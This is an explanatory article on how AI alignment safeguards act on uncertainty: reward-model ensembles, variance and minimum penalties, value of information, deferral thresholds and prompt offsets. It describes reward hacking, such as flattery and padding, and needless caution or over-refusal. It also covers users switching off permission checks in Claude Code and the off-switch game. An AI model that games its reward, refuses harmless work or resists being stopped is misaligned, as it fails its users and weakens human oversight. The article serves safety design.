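# Decision-relevant and decision-irrelevant uncertainty in AI alignment safeguards

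## Safeguards that act on uncertainty

In AI safety, a safeguard is a mechanism that developers add to a system to prevent harm. Some safeguards respond to uncertainty, following the everyday rule that people should take more care when they don't know what an action will do. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, software applies this rule by estimating how uncertain a model is and making the system more careful as the estimate rises.

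These safeguards work in three steps. First the system estimates its uncertainty, for instance by measuring how much several models disagree when judging the same output. Then a formula turns the estimate into a number, or a threshold turns it into a yes or no. Finally the system uses the result to lower the score of an output, avoid an action, or hand the choice to a person (deferral).

The middle step, which turns disagreement between models into a penalty, discards information about what the models disagree on. A five-point disagreement produces the same penalty whatever its subject. A safeguard can therefore work as designed and still protect nobody, because the uncertainty it measured had no bearing on the decision or on the harm that might follow.

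### Kinds of uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty by source into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give even odds on both, but study can resolve only the uncertainty about the word. The distinction is not fixed, since an outcome that looks random may become predictable once someone measures one more thing.

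Whether uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance matters little to a system that must decide at once. It matters a good deal to one that can wait or ask, because asking can reduce ignorance but not chance. Even when a system can fill a gap in its knowledge, doing so may not be worthwhile. Suppose a vet hears that a dog has hurt its kichwa and does not know the word. The vet needs to learn what it means if they plan to examine only one end of the dog, but not if they are going to X-ray the whole dog anyway.

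Uncertainty is decision-relevant when resolving it could change which action is best, and decision-irrelevant otherwise. The vet's uncertainty is epistemic in both cases but decision-relevant in only one. Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, the expected gain from learning a fact before acting instead of after.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further and argues that the usual vocabulary is incoherent, since researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities. It proposes starting from the decision instead, by listing the possible actions, assigning a loss to each outcome, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Two people with identical beliefs can then have different amounts of uncertainty if they face different choices. If the task is to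 guess a number and the loss is the squared error, the definition gives the variance, the standard statistical measure of spread. This is a slight problem for safeguards that penalise variance, because they measure uncertainty as if the task were to guess a score, when the task is to choose a response.

### Reward models and overoptimization

Many of these safeguards protect against the faults of one component, the reward model, which developers train on human or AI judgements to score a system's outputs. In the usual set-up a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

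$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for $y$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

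The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding ten points to both leaves the predicted preference unchanged. A reward model can therefore add any constant to all its scores for one prompt (a prompt offset) without changing which response it ranks first.

The formula also doesn't show why a predicted preference is 50%. It can mean that people are evenly split, or that the model's training data contained nothing like these two responses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) points out that an ordinary reward model, which outputs one number per response, gives no measure of its own uncertainty. Anyone who wants such a measure has to build it separately.

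Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three stages: train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to preference judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Best-of-n sampling is an alternative that takes less compute and leaves the language model unchanged. The system draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

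Both methods optimize a proxy reward, the score, in place of the true reward, the quality that people want the score to measure. The proxy contains errors, and optimization tends to favor responses that benefit from them. A reward model may overrate a single response by chance, but if a system draws a thousand responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response is quite likely to be overrated, because errors that raise a response's score also make it more likely to be selected. Flattery and padding are familiar results. Overoptimization means pushing the proxy up until the true reward stops rising or starts to fall. People also call it reward hacking when the system exploits errors in the proxy.

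The standard brake is the KL penalty, which Hahami and colleagues include in their description of ordinary RLHF. With the penalty in place, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the same model before this stage began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first model's output distribution has moved from the second's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The KL penalty contains no estimate of uncertainty. It charges the same for a given shift towards responses that the reward model judges well as for one towards responses that it badly misjudges. Safeguards that act on uncertainty are an attempt to tell these apart.

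### Three safeguards at work

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and an ensemble of three reward models scores two possible responses. Response A explains a known interaction and refers the user to a pharmacist. Response B cheerfully says yes. The reward models differ only in the random seed used in training. All three give A a 6, while B gets 9, 9 and 3. B therefore has the higher average score, 7 compared with 6.

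Hahami and colleagues discuss two ways to combine the scores more cautiously. One uses the lowest score, which gives 6 for A and 3 for B. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. B's variance is 12, so with a multiple of 0.1 its score drops to 5.8, while A, on which the models agree, stays at 6. Either rule selects A. Both are pessimistic in the technical sense that they act on a lower estimate of reward where uncertainty is higher. Ensemble disagreement has other uses. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates in reward models, lists schemes that discard uncertain samples and schemes that choose which comparisons people should label.

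A delivery robot can cross a frozen pond or go around by road. Taking the road earns 6 points regardless of the ice. Crossing the pond earns 10 points if the ice is thick and loses 100 if it is thin, and the robot estimates a 2% chance that the ice is thin. A planner that maximizes the average score chooses the pond, because crossing it earns 7.8 points on average.

Simeone's lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describe a more careful rule. The planner forms a set of possibilities that contains the truth with at least some chosen probability, then picks the action whose worst result within that set is best. If the designer asks for 99%, the set has to include thin ice, the worst result of crossing is a loss of 100, and the robot takes the road. If the designer asks for 95%, the set can contain thick ice alone, and the robot crosses. The estimated chance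 of thin ice is 2% in both cases, so the robot's choice changes only because the threshold does.

A user tells an office assistant, a language model that can operate a computer, to delete the old project folder. Two folders fit the description, and the assistant is 80% confident that one of them is the right one. It follows a simple rule of asking the user whenever its confidence is below 90%, so it asks. In Simeone's framework, abstaining and passing the choice to a human is another possible action, with its own penalty.

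Such a rule should consider the consequences of a mistake as well as confidence. In *Act or Clarify?*, a study of when people ask clarifying questions, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) reason that uncertainty should matter most when a mistake would have serious consequences. Someone looking for a pot in one of three kitchen cabinets loses only a few seconds by opening the wrong one, but someone who has to break down one of three doors with a sledgehammer should ask which one first. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, adds that slight uncertainty may be tolerable before a step the agent can undo but unacceptable before one it can't.

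### Two ways to misspend uncertainty

A safeguard can act on uncertainty that cannot change the outcome. Suppose the same three reward models score two birthday poems, giving the first 4, 9 and 14 points and the second 6, 11 and 16. Each model scores the second poem two points higher, so all three predict that 88% of people would choose it. The models differ only in their prompt offsets, yet each poem's scores have a variance of 25, about twice that of the dangerous answer about medicines. A rule that sends the outputs whose scores vary most to a human reviewer would put both poems ahead of the dangerous answer in the queue.

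The other safeguards can go wrong in the same way. A planner that avoids whatever it cannot predict will avoid a road with blowing leaves, even though the leaves don't affect the delivery. An assistant with a 90% rule will ask which of two fonts the user prefers for a draft that nobody else will read. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) uses the term "actionable indeterminacy" to distinguish uncertainty that can stay unresolved from obstacles that someone has to resolve before the system acts, and it introduces a test of whether language models can make this distinction.

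Needless caution makes systems less safe as well as less convenient, partly because it makes them less useful. Users get no help from a model that refuses their harmless requests, and they gain little from an agent that stops to ask whenever its confidence drops, so they look for ways around the safeguard.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides some evidence of this. By default, it used to ask permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The requests did not depend on an estimate of uncertainty, so these figures show how people respond to frequent questions, not how well any such estimate works.

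People who leave the checks on may stop reading them, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented for approval. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges while arguing for its own replacement for the requests. The higher rejection rate for plans is more informative, and suggests that people do push back when a question touches something they care about, although plans may also need correcting more often than commands do.

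Requests whose answers cannot change what a system does take a reviewer's attention away from those that matter. Suppose a conscientious reviewer receives 200 requests a day and has time to read 50 properly. If five of the 200 matter and nothing marks them out, the reviewer will properly read one or two of those five on average. If the queue contains only the 40 requests whose answers could change what the system does, the same reviewer can read them all, including the five that matter.

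The opposite mistake is to be confident about something that can cause harm. If all three reward models in the medicines example give the cheerful yes a 9, the variance is zero. The average, the minimum and the average less a penalty all come to 9, so each rule selects the dangerous answer. Hahami and colleagues say that the variance is useful only if it tracks real epistemic uncertainty, and that the members of an ensemble can share failure modes. *RewardUQ* puts a range around each score, counts a comparison as confident when the two ranges do not overlap, and keeps a separate tally of comparisons on which the model is confident and wrong.

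This problem is not limited to reward models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that trained image classifiers often fail on some images while reporting high confidence. The assistant that is 99% sure of the wrong folder makes the same kind of mistake, as does the robot on the pond if its designer settles for 95% or if it has no information that ice can be thin. In each case, the third step never happens because the estimate in the first step is too low or the threshold in the second excludes the danger.

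More caution across the board will not fix this. Raising the multiple on the variance from 0.1 to 10 increases the penalty on each birthday poem from 2.5 points to 250, but the penalty on the answer that all three models wrongly score highly stays at zero.

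## Value of information as a test of relevance

Variance depends only on the scores, whereas the value of information also depends on the choice. To calculate the value of information, someone lists the available actions and the facts they don't know, estimates how good each action would be in each case, and compares the best they can do now with the best they could do after learning more.

### The price of an answer

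Suppose the office assistant has found the right project folder and can either delete it or archive it. Deleting is worth 10 points if another copy exists and -1,000 if this is the only one. The assistant thinks there is a 0.02 probability that this is the only copy. Archiving is worth 5 points either way. Deleting is worth -10.2 points on average, so the assistant should archive. If it could first find out whether another copy exists, it would delete in 98% of cases and archive in the other 2%, for an average of 9.9 points. Finding out therefore adds 4.9 points on average, and the assistant should not check if doing so would lose more than that.

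Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information:

$$\mathrm{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\max_a u(a,s)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a state, meaning one complete way the unknown facts could turn out, $u(a,s)$ is the worth (utility) of action $a$ in that state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by the agent's probabilities. The first term is the average utility when the agent can choose the best action for each state. The second is the highest average utility the agent can get by choosing one action for all the states.

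An agent can seldom learn everything at once. For a single unknown $x$, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{EVPPI}(x) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid x\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

This is the expected value of partial perfect information. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for deciding which inputs of an engineering model to study further.

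Most answers are also unreliable. If a signal $z$, such as a test result or a person's reply, is only evidence about the state, it takes the place of $x$:

$$\mathrm{EVSI}(z) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid z\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

Raiffa and Schlaifer developed this calculation, the expected value of sample information, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). The expected value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any signal. In *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems*, Langtry, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) apply both formulas to sensors and ground tests and compare the results with the cost of the data.

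Suppose the assistant asks a colleague whether another copy exists, and the colleague is right 90% of the time in either case. A reply that there is another copy lowers the chance of an only copy from 2% to about 0.2%, which makes deleting the better choice, and the question is worth 2.4 points. If the colleague is right only 80% of the time, the same reply lowers the chance to 0.51%. Deleting is better than archiving only when that chance is below 0.495%, so the assistant would choose to archive regardless of the reply. The question is then worth nothing, even though the reply is evidence about something that matters.

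### When an answer is worth nothing

Perfect information has zero value exactly when one action is best in every state that has positive probability. To prove this, let $a^*$ be an action with the highest average utility and rewrite the first formula as

$$\mathrm{EVPI} = \sum_s p(s)\,\big[\max_a u(a,s) - u(a^*,s)\big]$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of state $s$. No bracket can be negative, since no action beats the maximum. The sum is therefore zero only if the bracket is zero in every state with positive probability, which means that $a^*$ is best in all of them. Conversely, if some action is best in all those states, no other action can have a higher average. That action can serve as $a^*$, which makes every bracket zero, and so the sum.

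The argument also works for a single unknown $x$, with the average utility of action $a$ given $x$ in place of $u(a,s)$. Learning $x$ has zero value exactly when the same action is best on average for every value of $x$.

Now suppose the assistant's employer is waiting to hear whether a client will renew a contract. Renewal adds 200 points and refusal subtracts 200, whatever the assistant does with the folder, and the two are equally likely. Like a prompt offset, the client's decision changes the scores for archiving and deleting by the same amount. Archiving beats deleting by 15.2 points on average in either case, so learning the decision early is worth nothing to the assistant.

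The usual measures of uncertainty rank the two unknowns in the opposite order. One such measure is Claude Shannon's entropy, which measures in bits how much information an answer carries and depends only on the probabilities of the possible answers.

| | Contract renewal | Whether this is the only copy |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 bit | 0.14 bits |
| Variance of the outcome | 40,000 | about 20,000 if the assistant deletes |
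| Standard deviation | 200 | about 141 if the assistant deletes |
| Value of perfect information | 0 | 4.9 points |

A rule that refers a choice to a person whenever the standard deviation exceeds 150 would apply to deleting the folder because of uncertainty about the renewal. It would also apply to archiving the folder and renaming a file. Once the client decides about the renewal, the standard deviation for deleting drops from about 245 to 141 and the rule no longer applies, even though the chance of destroying the only copy has not changed.

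If each of the three reward models is equally likely to be right, the zero-value test also sorts their examples into relevant and irrelevant uncertainty. All three models give the top score to the second birthday poem, so finding out which model is right has no value. In the medicines example, the cheerful yes averages 7 points and the careful answer averages 6. Someone who knew that the third model was right would choose the careful answer, which raises the average from 7 to 8, so finding out is worth one point.

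Testing unknowns one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. Suppose someone can bet that two covered coins show the same face, winning 1 point if they do and losing 2 if they don't. Looking at one coin leaves the odds even, so they decline the bet whatever they see, and the look has no value. Looking at both is worth half a point on average, because they can bet only when the faces match, which happens half the time. A system that discarded every unknown with zero value on its own would ignore both coins.

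### Measures that leave out the decision

In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found decision analysis, objected to using Shannon's entropy as a guide to decisions. If a person is as likely to lose everything in the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, Shannon's measure assigns the same amount of information to both events. Howard argued that no theory based on probabilities alone could describe how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision.

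The paper's main example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost would add 1/96 to that, while knowing the rival's bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The rival's bid has only twice the range of the cost and one more bit of entropy, but knowing it is worth much more because the company can then bid just below the rival whenever it wants to win the contract. Knowing both facts adds 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains.

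Straub and colleagues give an example in which a buyer chooses between three protection systems that cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros. The strength of each system is uncertain, with the same standard deviation. The expected damage is 5.31 million euros with the cheapest system, 0.84 million with the middle one and 0.12 million with the most expensive, so the middle one has the lowest expected total, at 15.84 million. Learning a system's exact strength would be worth 459,000 euros for the cheapest, 81,000 for the middle one and nothing for the most expensive. The most expensive system would still cost more than the middle one's expected total even if it prevented all damage. Studying the cheapest system is worth the most because the buyer would switch to it if it proved strong enough.

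Variance ranks inputs correctly when the task is to estimate a number and the loss is squared error. Straub and colleagues show that, in that case, an input's share of the variance equals its share of the information value.

Engineers have also used information value as a measure of uncertainty in its own right. Yoon, Qian and Dougherty (2013), in *Quantifying the Objective Cost of Uncertainty in Complex Dynamical Systems*, proposed the mean objective cost of uncertainty (MOCU), the expected rise in operating cost that uncertainty about a system causes:

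$$\mathrm{MOCU} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[C(\theta,\psi^*) - C(\theta,\psi_\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the true state of the system, $C$ is the cost, $\psi^*$ is the action with the lowest average cost, and $\psi_\theta$ is the action that someone who knew $\theta$ would choose. If costs are treated as negative utilities, this quantity is the expected value of perfect information. *Experimental Design via Generalized Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty* (Boluki, Qian and Dougherty, 2018) also describes it as the smallest expected regret an agent can achieve, where regret is the shortfall from the best action. Archiving the folder has a regret of 5 points in 98% of cases and zero in the rest, so the expected regret is again 4.9 points.

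Researchers first applied MOCU to gene networks. A researcher wants an intervention that makes a cell less likely to end up in a cancerous state, but doesn't know how some of the genes regulate each other. The researcher chooses the experiment expected to reduce MOCU the most, and can stop when another experiment would hardly reduce it. The book chapter *Optimal Experimental Design* contrasts this aim with reducing a model's uncertainty in general, as measured by entropy. Boluki and colleagues show that two established methods for choosing experiments, Knowledge Gradient and Efficient Global Optimization, perform the same calculation under each method's own assumptions. *Quantifying the multi-objective cost of uncertainty* (2020) extends the measure to systems with several objectives.

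### Acting carefully and finding out

Whether an unknown should change what an agent does now is separate from whether it is worth resolving. The risk of destroying the only copy should change the action now, because an assistant that ignored it would delete the folder, which is 15.2 points worse on average than archiving it. Archiving is still the right choice if the one person who knew about the copies has left and nobody can find out, even though no question is then worth asking.

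An uncertainty can also be worth resolving when it does not change the best immediate choice. If there is a 0.1% chance that the assistant would be deleting the only copy, deleting is still the best immediate choice, at about 9 points. But a certain answer would be worth about 1 point, because one time in a thousand it would leave the assistant 1,005 points better off. The assistant should ask if asking loses fewer points than the answer is worth, and otherwise delete.

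For the buyer of a protection system, the most valuable fact would be the heaviest load the system will ever face. Straub and colleagues value knowing this load at 1.88 million euros, four times as much as any other single fact, but nobody can know it because it depends on chance. They therefore also calculate the value of knowing everything except what depends on chance, which is 0.92 million euros compared with 2.3 million for knowing everything, and they prefer to report the smaller figure. The load still matters to the choice, since it is the reason to spend 2 million more on the middle system than on the cheapest. Langtry and colleagues similarly criticize a study that calculated the value of knowing a building's energy demand before construction, because the result could not help a designer decide which data to collect.

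Pessimism lets a system act without resolving its uncertainty, while deferring to a person makes sense mainly when that person can supply information the system lacks. A safeguard that uses one threshold for both will sometimes send people questions they cannot answer, and sometimes make the system too cautious about something a quick check would settle. Methods for choosing which preferences to ask people about can avoid the first mistake by estimating how much an answer would improve the decision.

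The value of an answer also depends on which actions are available. If the assistant could only delete the folder or leave it alone (0 points), knowing whether copies exist would be worth 9.8 points. Being able to archive the folder halves that value, and a recycle bin worth 9 points whether or not copies exist would reduce it to about 1. A good fallback makes the answer less important, which is a reason to build one.

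More options can therefore make information less valuable. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that every possible piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision as in another only if the first amounts to the second plus a separate decision, with the payoffs added together. Adding options within the same decision does not guarantee this.

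### Free evidence

All this assumes that information can't make the expected outcome worse. The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard proof in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). He showed that getting free information before a decision never lowers the expected payoff, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the result to the order of averaging and maximizing, since an average of maximums is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. Frank Ramsey had proved a version in the 1920s, in a note published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

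Good's result concerns averages, so information can still turn out badly in a particular case. Howard returned to the bidding example in 1967 and found that a company that learns its own cost has a 7/32 chance of ending up worse off, although it gains slightly on average. For example, a company that learns its cost is low will bid less, and may then win a contract it would have won with a higher bid.

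The proof also assumes that finding out does not change the facts. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry, and so uses it up. An assistant that deletes a folder to see whether it can be recovered makes the same mistake. The agent must also expect to learn correctly from the answer and then choose the best action in light of it, since it has no reason to ask if it will act the same way whatever the answer is.

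The result can fail under other ways of making decisions. According to Skyrms, it fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what the action would be evidence of. An agent using this theory may turn down free information because looking at it would be evidence of something bad. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result also does not carry over to agents with imprecise probabilities, who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, under the plausible decision rules for such agents. Designers of cautious planners that work with sets of possibilities should therefore not assume that more information always helps by the planner's own standard.

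### The agent's own model

The formulas use the agent's own probabilities and utilities. Howard imagined someone buying information from a clairvoyant. The buyer has to decide whether to pay before hearing the information, so Howard averaged over what the clairvoyant might reveal, using the buyer's existing beliefs. This is the right calculation for someone who can only use what they know, but the result can be no better than those beliefs.

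Suppose the assistant wrongly believes that the office makes a reliable backup every night, and puts the chance that the folder is the only copy at 0.01% when it is really 2%. It will delete the folder, and it will value knowing for sure whether another copy exists at 0.1 points. At the true odds, knowing would save it 20.1 points on average. If the assistant rules out the possibility that the folder is the only copy, deleting is best in every state it considers possible, and the value falls to zero. The zero-value condition covers only states to which the agent assigns positive probability, so the calculation omits the danger when the agent is most badly wrong.

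A harm can also be missing from the utilities. If the folder contains records that a court has ordered the firm to keep, but the assistant's utilities cover only storage space and lost work, the order does not change the score of any action. The assistant can be entirely unsure whether there is an order and still calculate that finding out is worth nothing.

People who use these methods on physical systems know this problem. Boluki and colleagues describe a scientific gap between assumptions about a model's parameters and uncertainty about the real process. In one of their examples, a search for better metal alloys, the full simulation is so slow that they calculate the costs with a simpler model fitted to its results. An experiment that matters because of something the simpler model leaves out will therefore score too low.

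For reward models, this means the test rules out false alarms more reliably than it detects dangers the models miss. When all three models wrongly prefer the cheerful yes, learning which one to trust has no value, just as with the birthday poems, so the calculation doesn't distinguish the dangerous case from the harmless one. The same weakness appears in the off-switch game, a formal model of when a machine should let a person stop it. In that game, a machine that is certain of what the person wants calculates no benefit from waiting.

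Designers can at least check how much a low value of information depends on the agent's probabilities by calculating the probability at which a question becomes worth asking. If asking loses 1 point, the question about copies is worth asking once the chance of an only copy exceeds about 0.1%. An assistant that puts the chance at 0.01% can skip the question unless its estimate is too low by a factor of ten or more. Designers can compare that margin with how often the office's backups have failed. The check does not help with the court order, because no probability makes a question worth asking if the utilities omit the harm. Weighting uncertainty by possible harm has the same limit.

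## Penalising disagreement between reward models

Ensembles are the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ*. Lowering a response's score when the ensemble's members disagree about it should keep a language model away from responses that one member overrates by accident. But some of the disagreement is irrelevant to which response is better, and under some rules for combining the scores it can still change which response scores highest.

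### Training the members and combining their scores

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed. The seed determines the order of the training data and the starting values of the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score. They trained each model on all the data, because training on less makes each one worse.

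Five full reward models need five times the memory of one. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) avoided most of this extra memory use in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* by partly training one 2-billion-parameter reward model, freezing its body, and attaching nine more final layers, or heads. The ten heads have 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and the ensemble takes up 9.34 gigabytes instead of about 90.

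Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ that $K$ members give a response:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

One member that badly overrates a response can still pull up the mean, so the mean is not a pessimistic rule. Taking the minimum, or worst-case optimization, protects against this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. The last rule, uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracts from the mean the variance multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the developer chooses.

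This variance formula divides by $K$, whereas Hahami and colleagues divide by $K-1$, the usual correction for a small sample. The choice matters when there are few members. In the medicines example, the cheerful yes scored 9, 9 and 3, which gives a variance of 12 with the correction and 8 without it. At a weight of 0.1, its penalised score is 5.8 with the correction and 6.2 without it. The careful answer scores 6, so this weight favours it only with the correction.

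### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a contest with an imaginary adversary. Let $p$ be a probability distribution over the true reward of a response. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score equal probability. The adversary replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from $p$. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

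$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\}$$

To find the minimum, shift $p$ towards low rewards by defining $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing out the divergence between $Q$ and $Q^*$ shows that, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log Z$$

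A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best with $Q^*$, which leaves

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

For the cheerful yes, with its scores of 9, 9 and 3, the formula gives these values:

| Price $\beta$ | Effective reward | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
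|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | −33 |

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can barely move and the effective reward approaches the mean, 7. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the adversary can move almost freely and the effective reward approaches the minimum, 3. The careful answer stays at 6 for every $\beta$ because the members agree on it. As $\beta$ falls, the careful answer becomes the higher-scoring one somewhere between $\beta = 5$ and $\beta = 4$.

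The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula as a series:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance, and $\kappa_3$ a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. For a Gaussian distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the penalty is exact with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For other distributions, it is an approximation that gets worse as $\beta$ falls. The −33 in the table is far below the lowest score any member gave, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify it.

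Each rule therefore implies an assumption about the errors. The mean assumes that uncertainty is unimportant. The minimum allows for a reward model that is arbitrarily wrong, and it ignores how many members gave the low score. The variance penalty assumes that the scores have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. That assumption does not hold in an example from Hahami and colleagues, where eight members of an ensemble score a response highly and two flag it.

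The formula also suggests a value for the weight. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the language model, although they note that the two coefficients do different jobs and need not be equal. With a shared $\beta$, the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used would imply a variance weight of 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they chose. Hahami and colleagues suggest that weights set by trial and error may compensate for poor variance estimates. With five ensemble members, the typical error in the variance is 71% of its true value, even if the scores are Gaussian. Reducing that to 10% would take about 200 members.

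Uncertainty alone does not justify a lower score. The same paper derives a second formula from a Bayesian calculation with no adversary. Both signs in that formula are positive, so disagreement raises the effective reward. At $\beta = 5$ the cheerful yes would get 7.7. The case for pessimism is that optimization favors overrated responses, so a high score from a divided ensemble is more suspect after a search than before it.

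### Prompt offsets

All these rules compare scores from different ensemble members as if they had a common zero. Bradley-Terry training does not set one, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum and median of an ensemble's scores are meaningless if this constant differs between members.

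An offset does no harm when there is only one reward model. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Adding an offset $C(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{C(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. Best-of-n sampling is also unaffected, because all n responses answer the same prompt and their rewards shift by the same amount.

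In an ensemble, each member can have a different offset. Suppose three reward models score response A at 4, 0 and −3, and response B at 5, 1 and −4. The first two put B one point ahead and the third puts A one point ahead. Now suppose that the three models have offsets of 4, 0 and −4 for this prompt. Without them, A scores 0, 0 and 1, while B scores 1, 1 and 0. Every model's preference is exactly what it was, but the rules for combining the scores give different results:

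| Rule | A, with offsets | B, with offsets | A, without | B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Minimum | −3 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 8.2 | 13.6 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −3.78 | −6.11 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Effective reward, $\beta = 1$ | −1.95 | −2.91 | 0.24 | 0.55 |

With the offsets included, the minimum selects A, although two of the three models favor B. The third model's offset is so low that it gives the minimum for both responses, so the rule is equivalent to using that model alone. The minimum is also supposed to protect against a model that overrates a response, but nobody can tell whether a model does so without a shared zero. Removing the offsets gives A and B the same minimum.

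The variance penalty selects A as well, and switches to B when the offsets are removed. To see why, let $r_i$ be a member's score without its offset $c_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_i + c_i) = \mathrm{Var}(r_i) + \mathrm{Var}(c_i) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, c_i)$$

The variance of the offsets, 10.7 here, is the same for both responses, so it cannot change their order. This is why the two birthday poems received equal penalties. The covariance, however, differs between responses. It adds 2.7 to B's variance, because the member with the highest offset is one of those that favor B, and subtracts 2.7 from A's. If the offsets were −4, 0 and 4 instead, the two variances would swap and the penalty would help B. Which response wins can therefore depend on offsets that training does not constrain.

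The exact formula has the same fault. With offsets, it weights each model in proportion to $e^{-c_i/\beta}$, which at $\beta = 1$ puts 98% of the weight on the third model. Only the mean avoids this, because averaging turns the three offsets into one constant added to both responses' scores.

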